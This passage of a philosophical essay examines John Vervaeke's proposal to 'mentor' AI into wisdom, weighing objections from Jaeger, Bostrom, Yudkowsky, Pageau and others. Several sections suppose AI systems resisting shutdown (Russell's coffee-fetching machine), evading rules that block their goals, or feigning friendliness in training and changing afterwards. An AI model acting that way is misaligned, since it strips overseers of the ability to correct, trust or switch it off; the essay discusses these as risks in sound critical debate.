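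Johannes Jaeger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from biology in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger, who later led the paper on relevance realization that Vervaeke co-wrote, argues that algorithms only imitate agency. Engineers keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as possible so that the same hardware can perform many different tasks. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the genes code for enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy those genes. Jaeger thinks a robot body would not remove this difference, because engineers would still have to supply its sensors and motors and the rules that connect them to the program. A program would need to build its own hardware for its own purposes. Jaeger doubts that this will happen soon and expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory.

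Jaeger's argument is a strong account of how organisms differ from computers, but a weaker guide to what computers will be able to do. This is partly because Jaeger includes setting one's own goals in the definition of general intelligence, so a system without intrinsic goals fails however well it performs. Some of the supporting claims are also out of date. Jaeger says that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity, but people now give language models vague requests and often get what they meant. Jaeger's conclusion that a dangerous, independent AI is extremely unlikely doesn't follow, because a system that only imitates an agent pursuing a harmful goal can do the same damage as a real one.

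### Self-correction without a body

A functionalist, who thinks a mental capacity depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, would object earlier in the argument. To correct itself, a system needs a standard, a way to detect that it has fallen short and a way to change what it does next. None of these obviously requires a metabolism. In *Auto-poetic agents*, the blogger michael-dean-k (2025) makes a brief version of this objection. He argues that Vervaeke treats chatbots as if they were all of AI, when people can program agents with the kinds of memory Vervaeke says are missing. This is a little unfair, since Vervaeke has urged people not to look only at language models, and by participatory knowing he means more than a type of memory. But michael-dean-k also warns that agents without wisdom would create "a hellscape", which is close to Vervaeke's fear.

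Language models now correct themselves to some extent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Nobody showed the model how to check its work, but during training it began to stop partway through a solution, go back over a step and try something else. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

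The ability is uneven, however. Later in 2025 the researcher Ken Tsui planted identical errors in text from a user and in what appeared to be a model's own answer. On average, the 14 models Tsui tested missed nearly two-thirds of the errors in their own answers, though they could correct the same errors in the user's text. None had R1-Zero's kind of training in long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The models' failure looks a lot like self-deception, but it is easier to correct than one of Perkins's self-reinforcing loops in a person. In September 2026, R3Con still hid the model's own first summaries from the model as a precaution.

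So models without bodies can learn to correct themselves, and training makes them better at it. Whether that meets Vervaeke's standard depends on what he means by caring. Suppose a model finds a mistake in its finished work that no grader would notice, and it would lose its reward by reporting the mistake. If it reliably reported such mistakes in situations unlike its training, that would be decent evidence that it cared about the truth in some useful sense. If Vervaeke accepted this, his standard would be testable, and a machine without a body might pass.

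He could instead say that any such machine is still imitating care, because it has no needs. Researchers could still test whether a machine maintains itself, but no behaviour could then count against the claim that only self-maintaining things care. This answer also fits badly with his reply to Schindler. He argued there that one can't neatly separate what consciousness is from what it does, so he can't easily dismiss everything a machine does on the grounds that the machine is the wrong kind of thing.

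The result also matters for the thresholds, because Vervaeke expects costly mistakes to push people towards machines that care. If ordinary training makes uncaring machines reliable enough for business, much of that pressure disappears, and companies may never have a commercial reason to give machines needs.

### Whether Vervaeke changed his mind

In early 2024, Vervaeke told Keating that people could in principle make machines with all four kinds of knowing, and he gave Schindler a qualified yes when asked whether a machine could have genuine insight. The published notes to his May 2025 lecture are more modest than its title, *What AI Can Never Be*, which sounds like a reversal. According to the notes, "the current paradigm" of AI is not equipped to produce consciousness, agency or true understanding, and language models lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. He had said much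 the same about language models in 2023 and 2024.

The June 2024 paper with Jaeger does not clearly contradict him either. In it, he, Jaeger and their colleagues write that only organisms, and not algorithms or other machines, are true agents, but by machines they mean physical devices that run algorithms. An artificial thing that really made and maintained itself would not be a machine in that sense, and Vervaeke had already told Schindler that mechanical computation would never be enough. He seems to have believed throughout that people might one day make a being that cares, and that it would have to be alive in the sense of making itself.

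His view of existing systems is less steady. In 2023 he thought deep learning already did part of relevance realization, but according to the 2024 paper, algorithms never face the problem of relevance because nothing is good or bad for them. According to the later lecture notes, language models have "forms of generalized intelligence", which he had denied to GPT-4, although one chapter of the lecture is about "the illusion of generalization". So he has become firmer about what computation cannot do, and perhaps a little more generous about how general its results can look.

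## Mentoring instead of programming

Suppose people cross the thresholds and make a machine that maintains itself, cares about the truth and keeps developing. They would still need some influence over what it develops into. Vervaeke's proposal goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that can keep growing beyond what it was will also outgrow any rules its makers wired into it.
2. People know only one way to shape such a being, which is the way they raise children. They mentor it until it holds standards as its own.
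3. A rational being has to care about its standards for itself, so it makes little sense to hand it a list of human values.
4. People should therefore orient these machines towards the true, the good and the beautiful, and not towards human preferences.

On Ken Lowry's channel, Climbing Mount Sophia, Vervaeke put the last step more bluntly. He would "align [the machines] to God" rather than to people, and he asked listeners to take the phrase non-theistically. The comparison with parenting is older than the book. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Rini (2017) called parenting the way people already teach morals to alien intelligences, and asked whether the same methods could work on robots.

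The first premise is less obvious than it looks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it stopped wanting them. On this view, a clever machine might well evade a rule that stands between it and its goals, but it would have no such motive to discard the goals themselves. So whether the machine holds a standard as its own matters much more than whether the standard came from a programmer or a mentor.

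In *A Courageous Response to the Theological Challenge of AI*, a Voices with Vervaeke conversation with Ryan Barton, Vervaeke compares an alignment code imposed from outside to demonic possession. But a machine that can outgrow its programming might also outgrow its upbringing, and he admits that parents have no guarantee of how their children will turn out.

The second premise offers too few options. Vervaeke calls mentoring "the only game in town" because he sees hardwiring rules as the only alternative. Yet he points out in the same conversation that nobody programs these machines line by line any more. Engineers train them on examples, feedback and written principles, which is neither hardwiring rules nor raising a child. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the values it describes and relies on the model's judgment.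 It also keeps a few absolute prohibitions and, for now, puts human oversight ahead of the model's wider ethical views. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control first. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

Parents also mix the two approaches. They explain why medicine is dangerous and lock the cupboard. The lock matters most while they can't tell how well the explanation has worked, and nobody can tell that yet with AI.

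### Silicon sages and the three outcomes

Vervaeke expects a machine that cared about the truth to acquire epistemic humility, an accurate sense of how little of reality it could ever grasp. He told Barton that confronting this mystery should also have a moral effect, which the machine would internalize.

Vervaeke calls such machines silicon sages so that nobody will mistake them for gods. They would be subject to the same standards as people and could form a community with them. He thinks they would still deceive themselves at times, as every intelligent being does. He compares them to his own students, some of whom now surpass him and come back to share what they have learned.

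From there he sees three possible outcomes. In the first, the machines become enlightened and help people do the same. In the second, they fail, and people learn from their failure what is special about human beings and so how to cultivate it. In the third, they become enlightened and leave, as the operating systems do in the film *Her*. He thinks the third is the least likely, because the enlightened people in recorded history did not behave that way. Their compassion grew to include other people, animals and reality as a whole.

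The second outcome would be harder to interpret than he suggests. His own example of flight counts against his interpretation, since centuries of failed flying machines showed only that the builders had the wrong design. The historical argument against the third outcome has a selection problem, since people call someone enlightened partly because of their compassion. A hermit who understood a great deal but lost interest in everyone would probably not have been called enlightened.

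The list also omits a machine that is very able, only partly wise, and still here. Much of the worry about AI concerns something like this, and one of the other speakers joked that the machines might ask people to leave. Barton gave Vervaeke an image from C. S. Lewis's space novels, in which evil is like a line on Mars and a square on Earth, and would be like a cube on Venus, where the beings are greater. Barton was hopeful, and concluded that people should form the machines well enough to limit their fall. But the image is also a reason to hesitate before mentoring such a machine at all.

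The psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, with colleagues (2026), also want wiser machines, but they concentrate on metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. They include in this knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Researchers can test for these abilities without first deciding whether a machine cares about anything. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, has a proposal closer to Vervaeke's. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he wants AIs to cultivate wisdom and an ever-widening scope of care, and increasingly to design their own successors with that aim.

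### From caring about truth to caring about people

A machine could be humble about how little it understands of the universe without being humble toward people, because it could also know, correctly, that it understands far more than any human being. It would then have no obvious reason to defer to us, or even to be nice.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this worry. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By the same reasoning, a machine could have the goal of finding the truth about everything and treat people as a source of data or an obstacle. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, it would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

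Vervaeke can draw most of his reply to the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom himself. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he deliberately makes no claim about rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Vervaeke also separates intelligence from rationality, so he can accept the whole thesis and add that his machines would be rational in the richer sense. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, so it leaves open what a particular kind of upbringing would be likely to produce.

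This saves the argument from contradiction, but it doesn't give anyone a way to build the right machine. Bostrom anticipates the reply, arguing that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a system could plan perfectly and be very powerful while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Someone still has to find out how to make a machine care about people, whether that caring is part of what Vervaeke means by rationality or has to come from something else.

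Schindler came close to this point in the Climbing Mount Sophia conversation. He asked whether a machine could ever simply behold another person as other, and suggested that seeing what is true is very different from correcting oneself. Vervaeke answered that people who have an insight not only fix a mistake but are also drawn to the reality it reveals and come to love it. That seems true of many insights, but people can harm what they love, as when an entomologist who loves beetles pins them to a board.

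Barton suggested a better candidate during the talk. He argued that people would have to "love up" the machines, by which he meant *agape*, the Christian term for a love that is given freely and helps the other person grow. Vervaeke agreed that the project needed this and said that Christianity was the idea's best philosophical home. Agape is also closer to how children learn to care about others, which depends more on being loved than on a passion for accuracy.

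Bostrom also allows for a few cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. In one, the agent wants to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. This closely resembles what Vervaeke calls aspiration, so mentors could try to give a machine that wish early on. They would have to instill it in addition to a love of truth, though, because a love of truth doesn't guarantee it.

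### What a child brings to its upbringing

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the alignment problem, criticized the idea of raising an AI in a loving family. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science fiction story he had heard about. In the story, the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. Their captain finds the lever that activates this ability, pries it off and takes it to his own ship, leaving behind the machinery it controlled.

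In Yudkowsky's view, kind but firm parenting works by acting on what evolution built into the child. An animal that grows a thick coat only when it is cold needs more genetic equipment than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond. Learning from a culture takes equipment too, which a lizard, for example, lacks. Children also do more than copy what they hear. When they grow up among adults who speak a makeshift mixture of languages, they turn it into a new language with a proper grammar. So a machine built to maximize paperclips would still maximize them even if people raised it kindly. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI's surroundings would affect it, but how they did so would depend on its design, which he thought was the hard part.

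Vervaeke can reply that he would mentor only machines that already had bodies, needs and a society of their own kind, but these conditions don't guarantee that mentoring would work. A lizard has a body and needs, and it makes and maintains itself as thoroughly as a person does, but it can't be educated as a person can. Living in a society might supply some of what is missing, but ants live in societies and can't be mentored either. Human children start with more specific traits, including a readiness to return kindness for kindness, and none of Vervaeke's thresholds clearly provides them.

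The stronger reply draws on language models, which he thinks little of. Yudkowsky was writing about programs whose responses somebody would have to design. A language model acquires many human patterns of response from text, including how people react to trust, insult or a reasonable explanation. It has no genes for any of this, but training has given it some machinery that mentoring could act on. That machinery may not work like a child's, and it could fail where a child's would not.

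That makes it hard to know whether an upbringing has succeeded. *The challenges of bringing up AIs* lists several AIs that could look the same from outside: one that has learned to be friendly, one that has learned to lie, one that will change completely once it is out of training, and one with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a human or as suffering. Parents face the first three possibilities with teenagers, and they cope partly because they were once teenagers themselves. People mentoring an AI can't draw on similar experience, because they have never been machines.

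Another difficulty comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work on caregiving, which stresses that carers help others pursue their own goals, which may differ from the carer's. Vervaeke accepts this for machines, and asks in his video essay what it would mean for them to flourish for themselves. Most companies, however, want a product that helps its customers flourish. If he is right about what mentoring involves, a company that mentored a machine could not properly own it.

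### Wiser parents and better reading

Mentors also have to be worth copying. Barton told Vervaeke that he used to react sharply when one of his three young children spilled a drink, a habit he traced to his great-grandfather's severe household. He had to see this fault in himself before he could stop passing it on. When he noticed how frightened his children had become of spilling things, he poured a cup of water onto the table to show them it was all right.

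Vervaeke doubts that many people are ready for this, because he thinks there is a wisdom famine. He told Keating how he demonstrates it to his students. He asks where they go for information, and they pick up their phones. He asks where they go for knowledge, and they say, a little less confidently, science or the university. Then he asks where they go for wisdom, and nobody answers.

Vervaeke gives two reasons for the famine. First, cultures used to maintain what he calls ecologies of practices, sets of exercises that balance one another and help people see through their self-deception. Religions usually housed these practices, and many people no longer find religion believable. Second, modern education concentrates on facts, which do little against bad habits. Smokers, for example, often keep smoking after being told that it is harmful.

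He finds some hope in this. AI builders could take intelligence for granted, because it develops in nearly any child who has food, safety and people to talk to. Wisdom is much rarer, and he doubts that many of the builders have it. A company that wanted a wise machine would therefore first need wise people to model it on. He concedes that companies may not want one. He may exaggerate how good those people have to be, since his own students surpassed him and fairly ordinary parents sometimes raise admirable children.

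The other task is to put more wisdom into the text machines learn from. Pageau, who also took part in the Climbing Mount Sophia conversation, worried that human language carries very old patterns, such as scapegoating, that a powerful machine could act out without anyone noticing. Vervaeke replied that the same record also includes the people who undermined those patterns, among them the Buddha, Plato and Jesus. People would have to make sure this material got into the data too.

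There is now some evidence that how AI is described in a model's training text affects how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened these differences but did not remove them.

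This is good support for the claim that text shapes a model's conduct, and it partially answers Yudkowsky, since these models had no inherited machinery. It supports the rest of Vervaeke's programme less well. The added documents were about AI, not wisdom in general, and they were synthetic, so producing them didn't require anyone to do good in the world, such as by ending a famine. Scoring better is also not the same as caring. The result suggests that alarming books about AI may make AI slightly worse, and these could include *Orientation*, whose publisher describes it in fairly alarming terms.

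### Greed, worship and conformity

Pageau was not persuaded by the comparison with children. He thinks a child comes out of people's nature, which is different from being made by them. In his view, a thing people make can only derive from them, so it will either increase some people's power or live as a parasite on human minds. Vervaeke answered that people do make their children, first biologically and then culturally, and that he and Coyne chose the word "mentoring" to avoid getting stuck on "making". This answer deals with the word better than with the worry about power, because companies own their models in a way that parents do not own their children.

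Pageau's second objection was that greed drives the whole enterprise. He said companies rush because they are afraid of coming last, and warnings don't slow them down. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who called AI extremely dangerous and then built his own. Vervaeke largely agreed, but said some people were listening. He said people inside the companies, whom he could not name, were trying to interest their colleagues in wiser AI. He put their chance of success well below 70% but significantly above zero.

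Vervaeke also pointed out that the horror of nuclear weapons had led governments to restrain their use. Schindler replied that governments had kept making the weapons more destructive. Vervaeke mentioned the treaties that reduced them, but conceded that governments had found ways around those. The precedent is not very comforting for a plan that depends on getting AI's upbringing right the first time, because most of the restraint came after two cities had been destroyed.

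The third objection concerned idolatry. Pageau said that people tend to worship what they make, which gives power to whoever controls it. The Quebec government had recently sent his daughter a survey asking whether students would tell their problems to an AI counsellor, on the grounds that it would have no human prejudices. Vervaeke shared the concern and said that cults were already forming around AI. He offered silicon sages as the answer, but Pageau thought a machine with enormous wealth behind it would be nothing like a real sage, because real sages are almost invisible and annoy the people who do notice them.

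Vervaeke replied that if a machine's intelligence could grow far beyond ours, so could its humility and care. He said Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha were remarkable for how well they adjusted to whomever they were talking to. That description is fair, but this skill doesn't reliably prevent worship, since Jesus and the Buddha both have religions named after them.

Schindler worried instead that people would align themselves to the machines, whereas most discussions of alignment assume that people will stay as they are while the machines change. When a drug relieves part of a psychological disorder, he said, people start to reinterpret the mind to fit the drug. AI could soon be designing homes, bus routes, menus, clothes and music, and people who spent their lives among the results might pick up its heartlessness.

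Vervaeke replied only briefly. He granted that people might diminish their sense of their own humanity in the face of the machines, but said that this was not inevitable and that there were alternatives. He could have added that a real sage would presumably notice when people relied on it too much and would make them think for themselves, as Socrates did by asking questions. But this would protect people only once such sages exist, and people can start conforming to the machines they already have.
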